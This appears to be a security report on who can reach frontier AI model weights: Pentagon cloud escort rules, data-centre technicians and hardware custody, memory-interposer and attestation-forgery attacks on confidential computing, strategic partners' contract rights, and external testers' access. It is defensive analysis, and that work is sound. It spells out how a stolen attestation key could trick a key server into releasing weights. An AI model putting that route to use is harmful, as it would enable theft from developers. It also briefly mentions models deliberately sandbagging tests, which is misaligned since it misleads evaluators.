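Three days after ProPublica's first report, Microsoft said it had stopped using engineers in China for the Defense Department's cloud. The same day, the Pentagon ordered a review of cloud providers' insider-threat programmes, according to GovWin's *Recent Defense Cloud Security Guidance and the Implications for Contractors* (2025).

On 27 August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the Pentagon had sent Microsoft a letter of concern about a "breach of trust", a milder warning than the notice that can lead to the end of a contract. He also ordered an outside audit of the escort programme, including code submitted by Chinese nationals, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon terminates use of China-based engineers to support cloud systems*. A separate investigation would check whether the engineers had put anything harmful into the department's systems.

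Neither inquiry appears to have published any findings. The Pentagon told ProPublica that it could not comment on whether the investigation had found anything. The lack of a known theft is only weak evidence that the escorts worked, because an escort who could not recognise a harmful command would not have reported it.

The Pentagon first tried to improve the escort arrangement. Its September 2025 rules, reported by ProPublica, banned staff in China but let engineers from "non-adversarial countries" continue under supervision. Escorts had to be technically qualified in the system they were giving the engineer access to. Cloud providers had to log the commands, the changed settings, the identities of the escort and the engineer, and the engineer's country of origin. An ordinary log might name only the escort, because the commands ran from the escort's account.

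In December 2025 the ban on adversarial countries became law. GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025) says the ban applies even if a US citizen supervises the work, so an escort no longer makes such access legal. The law also covers Russia, Iran and North Korea and requires the Pentagon to brief congressional committees on how well the controls work.

Accounts of the law differ on whom it bans. GovWin says it covers citizens of the listed countries, while ProPublica says it covers people based there. Stefanik's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–8*, a House proposal for the ban, also covered citizens. A Chinese citizen working in Seattle would be banned under GovWin's description but not under ProPublica's. Experts who criticised the escort system worried mainly about location, because someone living in China can hardly refuse a demand from its security services.

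The Pentagon tightened its cloud rules again on 30 June 2026. According to InfusionPoints' *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026), the new version allows escorts only for people who enter a building but have no electronic access, such as cleaners and delivery staff. Anyone who runs commands, connects remotely or views protected information has to meet the personnel requirements themselves, including a background investigation. Providers that cannot yet comply must document the gap and a plan to close it.

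InfusionPoints sells help with these rules, so it has an interest in presenting them as demanding. If it reads them correctly, the Pentagon went from asking for better escorts to rejecting escorts as a substitute for vetting in nine months. The stricter rule brings back the cost Microsoft wanted to avoid, and providers do not control the government's timetable for background investigations.

The rules for other federal customers have changed less. FedRAMP approves cloud services for federal agencies. Under its guidance on personnel security, providers must document any nationality requirements for each type of account. This documentation might not reveal another escort system, because an escorted engineer can work without an account. According to the Online News Association, ProPublica's reporter found in 2026 that FedRAMP's regulators had deferred to Microsoft despite serious concerns.

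### When watching works

An escort can stop a harmful command only if they understand it before it runs. Software can do much of this checking for routine work. The customer or provider writes a list of permitted commands, and the software rejects everything else. It might let an engineer restart a program but not copy a file elsewhere or change an access rule. AWS's Nitro servers take this furthest, since staff can use only the permitted commands.

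A list of permitted commands works less well for unusual faults, because nobody can predict every command an engineer will need. If the list is too short, engineers will keep asking for exceptions. If it includes general tools, such as one that runs any script, a dishonest engineer can hide almost anything inside a permitted command.

| Method | What it can stop | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
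| Escort with little technical knowledge | An engineer exploring the system or viewing customer data | Harm hidden in a script or a routine-looking change |
| Escort who knows the system | Most commands that do not fit the job | A subtle flaw, especially under time pressure |
| Automated command checking | Commands outside the permitted list | Misuse of a permitted command |
| Session recording | Nothing directly, though it may deter a thief | Anything that nobody reviews |

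Exceptions need a person who knows the system and has time to think. If the engineer submits a script in advance, the escort can read it, ask questions and try it on a test server. In a live session, the escort has only the engineer's brief description. An outage leaves less time for review, and some providers already skip the customer's approval in an emergency. A second engineer from the same team could watch during an outage, because they would at least know what a normal repair looks like.

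The escort must also be free to refuse. An escort from a staffing company may hesitate to delay a repair when the client is paying for the contract, particularly if earlier warnings changed nothing. The anonymous escort at Insight Global raised concerns with Microsoft over several years. Microsoft thanked the escort each time, but neither company would say whether it had acted on the concerns.

Recording each session helps investigators find out what happened, and may discourage misconduct by an engineer who expects someone to check. But watching 500 hour-long sessions a month would occupy about three full-time staff. Software can reduce the work by picking out sessions in which an engineer changed permissions or moved a large amount of data. Someone other than the escort should review the recordings, so that escorts aren't checking their own mistakes.

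An AI developer can supply good escorts for work on its own software, because its engineers know the code and do not depend on the visitor's employer for their jobs. It cannot easily do so for the cloud provider's systems, which the provider's engineers know far better, so it has to rely on the provider to pair those engineers with qualified colleagues. The developer can still limit the damage from a command the escort misses by holding its own encryption keys. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025) recommends this partly because it makes stored data harder for a provider's staff to read, but it does not protect the weights of a running model.

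## What can a technician with physical access to the servers take or alter?

A technician who can open a server can remove its drives, change its firmware or attach a device to it. An encrypted drive is useless to a thief without the key. Confidential computing, which hides a running program from the machine's administrator, gives less protection against someone with physical access. In 2025 researchers used cheap equipment to extract the secret keys that processors use to prove this protection is working.

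### Who works at the site

Builders may stay at an AI data centre for years, because owners often open finished halls while construction continues next door. Electricians and cooling engineers come back for maintenance. In a rented building, the landlord supplies guards and technicians, who may swap parts at the tenant's request. Server manufacturers send repair engineers, cleaners enter the halls, and disposal firms collect old equipment. A developer that rents servers from a cloud provider has no contract with most of the companies that employ these workers.

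A builder who never enters a working data hall cannot remove a drive, but could hide a device in a cable duct before the servers arrive. A cleaner may be alone with the racks at night but has no good reason to open one. A repair engineer has the tools, the knowledge and a legitimate reason to take a server apart, so theft by an engineer would be the hardest to tell from normal work.

### From the rack to the shredder

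Parts fail all the time at a large site. If 5% of 100,000 accelerators failed each year, technicians would replace about 14 a day, so guards cannot treat every opened server as an emergency. The route of a failed part depends on the contracts, but it usually includes some of these stages:

| Stage | Who holds the part | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Removal from the rack | The cloud provider's or landlord's technician | The technician reports a working drive as failed and keeps it |
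| Storage on site | The site operator | Someone takes the part before anyone counts it |
| Transport | A courier or disposal firm | The part disappears, or someone swaps it |
| Repair | The manufacturer or its contractor | Someone copies data or alters the part's software |
| Reuse | The original site or another customer | An altered part enters a rack, or old data reaches a stranger |
| Destruction | The site operator or disposal firm | The firm sells the part instead of destroying it |

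Custody of the part passes to another company when the courier or disposal firm collects it, and again when the part reaches a repair workshop. After the first handover, the site operator knows only what other companies report about the part.

Drives pose the most risk when they leave the site, because they keep their data without power. An accelerator's main memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, so a thief gets valuable hardware but no model weights. Its firmware remains, though, and someone could alter it during repair, so an accelerator poses more risk when it returns than when it leaves.

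One modern server drive can hold an entire one-terabyte model. RAND's suggested monthly output quota limits copying over a network, but it doesn't stop someone from carrying out a drive. Large storage systems split files across many drives, so a drive from one of them might hold only fragments of the model. But a server that runs the model may keep a complete copy on its own drives to restart quickly.

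### Morgan Stanley's discarded drives

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2022) fined Morgan Stanley Smith Barney $35 million for failing over five years to protect the personal information of about 15 million customers. To dispose of thousands of drives and servers, the bank had hired a moving and storage company with no experience of destroying data.

Morgan Stanley's mover sold devices containing unencrypted customer data to a third party, according to National Law Review's *SEC Fines Morgan Stanley $35 Million*. Devices then appeared in an online auction, and an IT consultant in Oklahoma bought drives that still held customers' data, according to Taylor's *Oops. Morgan Stanley pays $35 million fine after customer data turns up* (2022). Morgan Stanley settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

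The total cost was more than $163 million, or about $11 per customer, according to E-Scrap News. That includes a $60 million Treasury Department fine and a $68.2 million legal settlement, which also required the bank to hire a firm to look for the missing devices.

Getting this data required no break-in or bribe. If the data had been encrypted and the keys stored elsewhere, it would have stayed unreadable whatever the mover did with the drives. An AI developer can protect weights, training data and customer files the same way before any drive enters a rack.

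### Altered firmware and added devices

Most servers have a management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators remotely restart the server and update its firmware (built-in software). It works even when the main processor is off. A technician who installed altered software on the controller could regain access to the server over the network long after their physical access ended.

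Attestation, a signed statement of which software a machine is running, can reveal changed firmware, but only in components the security chip measures. Those may not include the management controller.

An attacker can also undermine attestation by changing a component. BadRAM, an attack disclosed in 2024, required only brief access to a server's memory modules to make two memory addresses point to the same location in memory. Wilke, whose dissertation describes the method, used it to forge attestation reports on AMD servers. The equipment cost $10, according to SecurityWeek. Intel and AMD have since released software fixes, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university whose researchers helped discover the attack.

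A technician could also plug a small computer into a spare network port to give an outsider access to the internal network. The site operator can make this harder by disabling unused ports and refusing connections from unknown devices. Neither step stops a device that sits between two legitimate components and passes their signals along.

Swapped parts can go unnoticed for a long time, even in an ordinary office. The FBI charged a US Customs supervisor with stealing processors, memory and drives from at least 46 government computers and replacing them with inferior parts, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Customs supervisor busted for stealing Core i7 CPUs*. The supervisor was an employee who did IT support and had written orders not to move computers or their parts. Records show processor trade-ins over 14 months. Hidden cameras recorded some of the swaps, and the supervisor admitted replacing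 parts.

Software could have caught much of this, because a computer can report which processor it contains. Data-centre operators can check each server's parts against their own records every time the server starts. This check would miss a component that someone has altered to report false details.

### How an attacker reads encrypted memory

Confidential computing encrypts data before it leaves the processor for the memory modules. Three attacks from 2025, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, place a small circuit board called an interposer between the processor and the memory modules. WireTap and TEE.fail only observe the traffic, while Battering RAM manipulates it to reach protected memory through a different address.

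All three exploit the deterministic encryption used in current server processors. As *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains, the same data at the same address always looks the same once encrypted. If a program repeatedly stores "yes" or "no" at one address, an observer who cannot decrypt anything still sees two patterns, and can read every later answer after learning which pattern means "yes". WireTap and TEE.fail recover secret keys in a similar way. A program that signs a document handles its key in small pieces, each with few possible values, and the observer matches the encrypted pieces against a list.

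Intel's earlier protection for personal computers did not have this weakness. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that moving away from that design helped raise the memory a processor could protect from 512 megabytes to one terabyte.

| Attack | Processors | Reported equipment | What researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | AMD | $10 | Forged attestation reports |
| Battering RAM | Intel and AMD, with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Access to protected memory |
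| WireTap | Intel, with DDR4 memory | Second-hand electronics | An attestation key, within 45 minutes |
| TEE.fail | Intel and AMD, with newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key, and signing keys from a program on an AMD server |

The 45-minute figure for WireTap comes from SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), WireTap and Battering RAM affected Intel's third-generation Xeon server processors, and TEE.fail extended the problem to the fourth and fifth generations and Xeon 6.

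The low cost matters because companies had dismissed such attacks as laboratory work. According to Chuang and colleagues, *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) gave an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for the equipment. They built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

An interposer alone is not enough. Chuang and colleagues also changed the server's operating system so that the data they wanted passed through the memory module they were watching. To do this on a server in use, a technician would probably need an accomplice with administrator access, but in a repair workshop the technician may control the whole machine.

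### How a thief could get the weights

None of the three attacks reads weights directly from an accelerator. According to *CloakLM* (2026), weights in the accelerator's memory are unencrypted even under Nvidia's confidential computing, because encrypting them would slow down every calculation. But manufacturers build this memory into the same package as the chip, so a technician cannot insert an interposer between the two, as they could with an ordinary memory module. Nvidia's system also encrypts the connections between accelerators in the same protected group.

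A thief could instead use a stolen attestation key to trick the developer's key server:

1. The thief extracts the attestation key from a genuine processor.
2. On an unprotected computer, the thief writes a false attestation document claiming that approved software is running in protected memory, and signs it with the stolen key.
3. The key server accepts the signature and sends the key to the weights.
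4. The thief decrypts a copy of the weight file.

An attestation key and a stolen drive holding the encrypted model file are each of little use alone, but together they could give a thief the whole model.

Chuang and colleagues showed that forged attestation works against real software. They ran a language-model chat program with no hardware protection and passed Nvidia's attestation using a report from a different computer. They did not use the method to steal a commercial developer's weights.

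### What Intel and AMD promise

Neither Intel nor AMD promises to stop an attacker who can open the server. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD said it planned no fix because physical attacks are "out of scope". Intel took the same position on the Battering RAM and WireTap attacks and declined to list them in the public catalogue of security flaws. Intel recommends an extra integrity check, available on its newer processors, against attacks that redirect memory addresses, such as Battering RAM, but does not claim that the check stops an attacker who only observes memory traffic.

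Nvidia's marketing promised protection against "anyone with physical access to the servers", according to Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025). But Nvidia's accelerators work alongside an Intel or AMD processor, so a developer should plan around the narrower protection that Intel and AMD promise.

Many customers buy confidential computing so that they don't have to trust the cloud provider. Intel and AMD can reasonably argue that the provider should guard the building, but if the protection depends on the provider's guards and technicians, those customers still have to trust the people they wanted to exclude.

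A real fix needs new hardware. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has said that it cannot change the memory encryption on current processors with an update. *TEE Anchor* (September 2026) also says that processors need a redesigned encryption engine. Some attacks on AMD's protection use only software and need no technician. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes one, and *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes another that targets an older generation of AMD server chips.

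Until new processors arrive, a developer can limit its key server to a list of individual processors at known sites. An ordinary attestation report can't replace this list because it looks the same whether the machine is in a guarded data centre or a garage, according to Flashbots' *Mind the Gap*. The list stops a thief who buys a second-hand server and extracts its key at home, but not a technician at an approved site, where the processors are already on the list.

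### Controls at the rack

Large cloud providers guard their buildings well. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post, describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control at a Google data centre. But a technician with a valid badge has already passed these controls. According to the post, the TEE.fail attack takes 15 minutes, which is short enough to fit inside a repair visit.

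In a shared building, a locked cage around the developer's racks keeps out other tenants and their contractors. Repair engineers still have to enter it, so the site operator needs technically qualified staff to escort them. The Pentagon's exception for escorted visitors without electronic access would be too loose here, because a visitor could still install an interposer without logging in. People who open servers need closer checks than cleaners do.

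Numbered seals can show that somebody opened a server between repairs, but they are less useful during a repair because the engineer has to break them. KU Leuven says an attacker can carry out Battering RAM without leaving a trace, and names maintenance staff as one possible route. If the attacker later removes the interposer used in the attack, seal records and camera footage may be the only evidence.

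Serial numbers help the operator track parts, but a thief can move the stickers. In a US export case, prosecutors allege that smugglers sent Nvidia servers to China and showed auditors non-working dummies, according to Scannell's *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia AI* (2026). Cameras allegedly recorded people removing labels with hair dryers and putting serial-number stickers on the dummies. One auditor allegedly received photos and videos of the dummies while enjoying entertainment that the buyer had paid for.

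An auditor can defeat this trick by having each server sign a random number with a key inside its processor, which a dummy cannot do. TEE.fail shows that a skilled attacker may be able to extract such a key, but forging a signature this way takes far more work than moving a sticker.

The safest way to dispose of failed drives is to shred them on site while two people check the serial numbers. The operator may then have to pay for the replacement, because a manufacturer may want the failed drive back before replacing it under warranty. Accelerators are too expensive to shred after every fault, so the operator should reinstall and check their firmware when they return from repair.

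Before any repair, the developer can also block the server from receiving keys, shut it down and erase its drives. The technician then finds no readable weights, even if the escort is careless. The processor still holds its attestation key, however, so if it has left the site or spent time unobserved, the developer should take it off the approved list and replace it.

### Sites with thousands of builders

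Escorts cannot watch everyone on a large construction site. With one escort for every five workers, 4,000 builders would need 800 escorts on each shift. Repairs require far fewer escorts. If each of the 14 daily accelerator replacements in the earlier example took an hour, two escorts could cover them, though repairs to drives, cables and cooling equipment would add work.

The operator has to keep builders away from working servers, with a solid wall, a separate entrance and badges that don't open the finished halls. Before servers move into a new hall, someone should search it for devices that builders could have hidden. This separation is hardest to maintain during emergencies and for electricians and cooling engineers, who work on systems that serve both the finished halls and those under construction.

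### Thefts so far

No confirmed theft or tampering inside an AI data centre appears to have become public. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because operators have little reason to announce a theft and may never notice an interposer.

However, thieves stole more than $100 million worth of equipment on its way to data centres after the start of June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit*, which cites NBC. Land Line's *Theft by deception continues to drive high-value losses* puts AI equipment thefts for the year at more than $150 million, apparently using figures from the freight-security company Overhaul. Thieves used deception, such as false paperwork or a fake carrier identity, in 92% of thefts of high-value technology shipments.

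Some thefts also involved force. In California, drivers disabled two escort vehicles while the trucks under escort drove away, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cargo thieves ram security escorts to hijack AI hardware shipments in California*. Investigators believe the truck drivers were complicit. WIRED, which first reported the thefts, could not confirm them with five law-enforcement agencies, but two freight-security specialists corroborated them. In another case, a tracking application tracked a shipment using false coordinates, according to IBTimes UK's *Organised Thieves Steal Over $100M in AI Data Centre Equipment*.

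Export controls make this hardware unusually profitable to steal. An Nvidia DGX B300 server costs about $550,000 in the United States and sells for more than $1.1 million in China. A criminal who bribes a technician may therefore want the accelerators rather than the model. New servers in transit contain no weights, but someone who intercepted one could alter its firmware and send it on. No such case appears to be public, but the risk is a good reason to check firmware on delivery as well as after repairs.

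## What do contracts with strategic partners let their engineers see?

Microsoft, Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in AI developers whose models they also host. Engineers from these companies may learn much more about a model than an annotator or a repair technician does. Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI, for example, covers model weights and research methods as well as finished products. All three companies also build their own models, so they compete with the developers they help.

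### From a licence to a login

A contract may give a partner a licence to use a model, a right to learn the research methods behind it, or both. Neither right determines which people can open the files. A partner could sell a model to millions of customers while only a dozen of its engineers have accounts that reach the weights. An engineer's account could also open more than the contract allows if nobody has limited it.

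Suppose a partner has the right to run a new model on its own chips. That right might reach individual engineers like this:

1. The two companies agree on a project, such as making the model answer faster.
2. The partner chooses engineers, and the developer approves them if the contract gives it a say.
3. The developer opens accounts for them on its own systems, or sends the partner a copy of the files.
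4. The engineers join the developer's meetings and chat channels, where they also pick up methods that no file contains.

Opening accounts is much safer, because the partner decides who opens a copy on its own servers.

How much an engineer needs to see depends on the job. Making a model faster requires access to its architecture and the code that runs it, but often not the real weights, because a file of random numbers with the same layout takes about as long to process. Checking the model's quality requires the real weights. For example, storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the size of the file and the time a chip spends reading it, but an engineer can only tell whether the answers got worse by testing with the real weights. Neither job normally requires knowing how the model was trained.

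### Engineers who move in

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide documents about their partnerships. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) reports that at least one partnership let each company place employees on the other's teams, where they could spend most of their time. One company described embedded employees as "the primary vehicle" for passing on information about technology and intellectual property.

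The FTC did not identify which company each finding concerns, and its evidence from the companies ends in September 2024. But it used the companies' internal documents, which are better evidence of what partners wanted than press releases are.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Microsoft and OpenAI. According to Piedmont Exedra (2026), Microsoft obtained the right to place 20 full-time employees at OpenAI and will in future be entitled to one for every ten OpenAI employees. This is a reporter's summary, so it may leave out conditions in the contract.

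At a ratio of one partner employee for every ten of its own, a developer with 1,000 employees would host 100 of its partner's staff. RAND's SL3 allows at most 100 people in total to run arbitrary code on the weights, so the partner's staff alone could reach that limit. The reported testimony covers how many people Microsoft may send to OpenAI, but not which of OpenAI's systems they can use. Many of them may work on products and never need the weights.

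### What Microsoft may use, and until when

Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI through deals in 2019, 2021 and 2023. In return, it received OpenAI's "know-how" and an exclusive licence to build commercial products from OpenAI's technology, though OpenAI could still sell its own products.

Nadella described these rights broadly in November 2023, after OpenAI's board briefly dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. He said that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation", along with the people, computing power and data to do so. TechRadar's *Most of Microsoft's $10bn investment in OpenAI has gone on cloud*, citing the news site Semafor, reported that Microsoft could keep using models such as GPT-4 on its own servers if the relationship broke down. If so, OpenAI could not end Microsoft's use of those models by closing an account.

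The early agreements gave Microsoft no rights to technology developed after artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defined AGI as a system that does most economically valuable mental work at least as well as a human. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI might declare AGI early to escape the deal.

The companies amended their agreement in October 2025. Microsoft (2025) said that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and that Microsoft's rights to models and products would continue afterwards. The companies amended the agreement again in April 2026 (Microsoft, 2026).

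| OpenAI's technology | Microsoft's rights under the October 2025 terms | April 2026 announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Models and products | Exclusive until AGI; rights last through 2032 and include models made after AGI | Licence through 2032, no longer exclusive |
| Research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not covered |
| Weights, architecture, and code for running and fine-tuning models | Microsoft keeps its rights; not classed as research | Not covered separately |
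| Data-centre hardware and software | Microsoft keeps its rights; not classed as research | Not covered |
| Consumer hardware | No rights | Not covered |

The October terms define research as the "confidential methods" used to develop models and systems. They also count models intended only for research or internal use as research, so Microsoft's rights may extend to models that OpenAI never plans to release. Weights and architecture fall outside the research category, so Microsoft would lose its right to the methods once AGI is verified, but not its right to the weights. The summary gives no separate end date for the right to the weights, which presumably ends in 2032 with the right to the models.

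It is unclear whether Microsoft still has a right to OpenAI's research after the April 2026 amendment. The announcement describes a licence for "models and products" and does not mention research or the expert panel. The October terms may still govern them, since an amendment normally leaves the rest of a contract in place. The amendment did remove one reason to argue about whether OpenAI has reached AGI. Quartz (2026) explains that Microsoft no longer has to assess this to work out what it is owed, because OpenAI's payments now run through 2030 whatever its technology can do.

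Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models on its cloud, Azure, and has rights to their weights. But the companies did not say in either announcement where the copies of the weights are, how many Microsoft engineers can open one, or whether those engineers also work on Microsoft's own models. Nadella told jurors that the agreements gave Microsoft broad access to OpenAI's technology but not operational control, according to Redmond Channel Partner (2026). Operational control concerns who runs OpenAI, so we cannot infer from his answer who can open its files.

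### Anthropic's two cloud partners

By early 2025, Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google about $2.55 billion, according to public reports collected by the FTC. Both reportedly hold non-voting shares. Both also offer Anthropic's Claude models to their cloud customers, Amazon through Bedrock and Google through Vertex AI.

Amazon's engineers also work with Anthropic on chips. Anthropic has described a "deep collaboration" with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip-design company, on future versions of Amazon's Trainium accelerators. The software for programming Trainium works only with Amazon's AI chips, so a developer that moves from Nvidia to Trainium has to rewrite the code that controls the chip. Rewriting it is easier if people who know the chip work closely with people who know the model. Google also designs accelerators, but the FTC's named examples of joint design are Amazon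 with Anthropic and Microsoft with OpenAI.

A chip designer can learn a lot about a developer's models without seeing their weights. If the developer asks for more memory or faster connections between chips, the designer can guess how large its next models will be and how it plans to split them across chips. In its summary, the FTC highlighted one cloud company's description of its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" into future needs for AI infrastructure. RAND's warning that an engineer can memorize an architecture also applies here, since work on chips may require a detailed description of one.

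Hosting can give a partner's staff early access to unreleased models. In at least one of the three partnerships, the developer could not release a new model on its own service before launching it on the partner's cloud. Under OpenAI's 2026 terms, its products also ship first on Azure, unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them. To launch a model on time, a partner's engineers probably have to install and test it while it is still secret.

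Hosting a model also usually puts its weights on the partner's machines, but that does not give the partner a right to study them. The partner's administrators may still be able to read them, depending on the limits on operator access and who holds the encryption keys.

The FTC studied three partnerships, two of them Anthropic's. It found that "multiple partnerships" gave the cloud company access to some of the developer's core technologies, which it lists as models, training methods and source code. At least one of Anthropic's partners must therefore have had access to something on that list. That may have been only the models the partner sells to customers, so the finding does not show that Amazon or Google could read Anthropic's training code.

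Anthropic's partners Amazon and Google now also serve its main rival, OpenAI. In February 2026 Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, which planned to buy two gigawatts of Trainium capacity, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). OpenAI had already agreed in 2025 to run services on Google's cloud. Advice that Anthropic gives Amazon about Trainium could therefore help OpenAI, even if Amazon's staff keep that advice confidential. A contract that keeps Anthropic's secrets from Amazon's own model builders would also need to keep them from engineers who support OpenAI.

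### Why partners want so much access

A partner has practical reasons to ask for deep access. It has to keep the service running, and the FTC found that developers met regularly with their cloud partners to fix problems that were blocking the developers' work. The developer also benefits. Altman said in 2023 that Microsoft's infrastructure, including a new AI chip that OpenAI had helped test, would make it possible to train more capable models and offer them more cheaply.

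A partner that pays for another company's research also risks being left with nothing if the two fall out. Nadella testified that Microsoft was "outsourcing" much of its core development to OpenAI and could not build two supercomputers, one for each company, according to GeekWire. He wanted access to the resulting intellectual property and wanted Microsoft to keep building its own knowledge. In an April 2022 email, he wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM and OpenAI to become the next Microsoft. IBM had relied on Microsoft for its personal computer's operating system, and Microsoft went on to dominate the industry.

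A partner that learns enough to survive without the developer also knows enough to compete with it. One cloud company said internally that its partnerships would serve as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. At least one cloud company had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. RAND lists this practice, called distillation, as an attack, though a contract may have allowed it here. The FTC did not assess whether any of this was illegal.

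The October 2025 terms let Microsoft pursue AGI on its own or with other companies. An engineer who takes one of OpenAI's training methods to Microsoft's model builders might therefore be using a right Microsoft paid for, while selling the same method to a third company would be theft. A security team that sees only that a file was opened cannot tell these cases apart unless it knows what the contract permits.

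Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, worth about $135 billion in October 2025, gives it a strong reason to guard OpenAI's secrets against outsiders but much less reason to keep them from its own researchers. Microsoft gains whether OpenAI or its own researchers use those secrets.

### Clauses that limit what engineers take back

The companies' public summaries contain few details about how they control individual engineers. A developer negotiating such a partnership would want the contract to cover at least six points.

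The contract can require a list of the engineers who may see each asset and the date each person's access ends. The developer should approve additions, because access granted to "Microsoft" or "Amazon" could otherwise extend to thousands of employees. The list should also cover copies on the partner's servers. The developer cannot check accounts there itself, so it needs a right to see the access logs.

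Engineers who see the developer's methods should not work on the partner's rival models at the same time, or for some months afterwards. This is difficult for the partner because few people have the necessary skills. One company told the FTC that only a few groups in the world understood how to train a large language model. Separation fails if one manager oversees both teams and sees the details of both projects.

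**Permitted uses.** A contract can allow a partner to run, test and speed up a model but forbid it to use the model's weights, methods or answers to train a competitor. The contract needs to mention answers specifically, because a partner that serves the model to its own customers may be able to collect them in huge numbers. Microsoft's October 2025 terms with OpenAI are looser. If Microsoft uses OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before anyone has declared it, its models are subject to thresholds on computing power. Those thresholds were far larger than the systems used to train leading models at the time, so they probably did little to restrict Microsoft in the near term.

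A partner's engineers may remember that a certain mix of training data worked or that an expensive experiment failed, and they cannot hand that knowledge back. It could save a competitor months. Some technology contracts contain a "residuals" clause, which lets staff use whatever they remember without notes. A partner will want one, because otherwise it could face a lawsuit whenever its own researchers have a similar idea. But the clause could give away much of what the rest of the contract protects for the developer. Refusing it helps only a little, because the developer would still have to prove where an idea came from. Keeping the partner's engineers away from methods they do not need is more reliable.

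A return or deletion clause should cover backups, compressed copies and fine-tuned versions as well as the original files. The partner can certify that it has deleted everything, but the developer has no sure way to check. The clause also has no effect while a licence lasts, so Microsoft could presumably keep whatever it needs to use OpenAI's models through 2032.

The developer needs a right to end access if a competitor buys the partner. That right should also apply to large minority stakes. Meta bought only 49% of the data vendor Scale AI, so a clause that required a majority would not have covered that deal.

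### When SpaceX bought Cursor

OpenAI used a change-of-ownership clause in August 2026. The coding assistant Cursor had offered OpenAI's models for years. SpaceX, which had merged with Musk's AI company xAI, agreed in June to buy Cursor's maker for $60 billion and completed the purchase in August, according to a news report by Shah and Kalia.

*Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (OpenAI, 2026) announced on 28 August that OpenAI intended to end Cursor's access, with a proposed shutoff date of 12 November. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of control. OpenAI also decided not to provide Cursor with future models, including the then-unreleased Astra.

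OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. It pointed out that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI also had a commercial motive, since it sells a competing coding assistant, Codex.

OpenAI used the clause to withdraw, but it gave the maximum notice under the contract so that programmers would have time to adjust. Cursor therefore kept its access for 76 days under a competitor's ownership. Even after the cutoff, programmers could still use OpenAI's models inside Cursor through their own OpenAI accounts, according to IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026).

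SpaceX began working with Cursor well before it owned the company. In June it said the two had been jointly training a model "for the past few months", according to Fortune (2026). A clause that applies only when ownership changes would not cover such a project. For earlier protection, a developer can require a partner to disclose any work on a rival model, and can limit the partner's access from that date.

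OpenAI could plan to cut Cursor off because its contract gave Cursor access to models, and nothing in OpenAI's announcement suggests that Cursor held the weights. A partner with its own copy of the weights could keep running the old models unless a court stopped it.

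## On what terms do external testers receive unreleased models?

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, company hardware, office space and access to many internal systems. Most external evaluators get much less, often only an account for prompting a model before its release. In return they agree to confidentiality, and the developer usually has a say in what they publish. These terms protect the model, but they can also keep unwelcome findings from the public.

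### Six levels of access

| Access | What testers can find out | What a leak could cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | What the model does for a normal user, and what it refuses | Early news of the model, and use of it until the developer closes the account |
| Queries with safeguards off | What the model could do for someone who got round its safeguards | Dangerous help for an attacker until the account closes |
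| Visible reasoning | Whether the model hides its abilities or plans to deceive | Text that a rival could use to train an imitation |
| Fine-tuning (further training) | Whether an attacker could add dangerous skills or remove refusals | A version without safeguards, usable while the account is open |
| Weights | How the model works inside, and how it behaves after any change | Permanent loss of control over the model |
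| Work on the developer's premises | How the developer trains and monitors its models | Research methods, and weaknesses in the developer's security |

Testers need a model with its safeguards off because a model that refuses a task, such as planning a cyberattack, may still be able to do it. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside specialists in cybersecurity and biology have tested the company's models both with and without safety measures. Some testers could also read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This helped them look for "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

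Fine-tuning takes more equipment than most testers have. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI fine-tuned a version to be as dangerous as possible, to see what an attacker might achieve. It asked outsiders to review the experiment instead of repeating it, because few organisations besides the big developers could run one on that scale. OpenAI changed its method in response to the reviewers' comments, but the reviewers still depended on OpenAI's account of the results.

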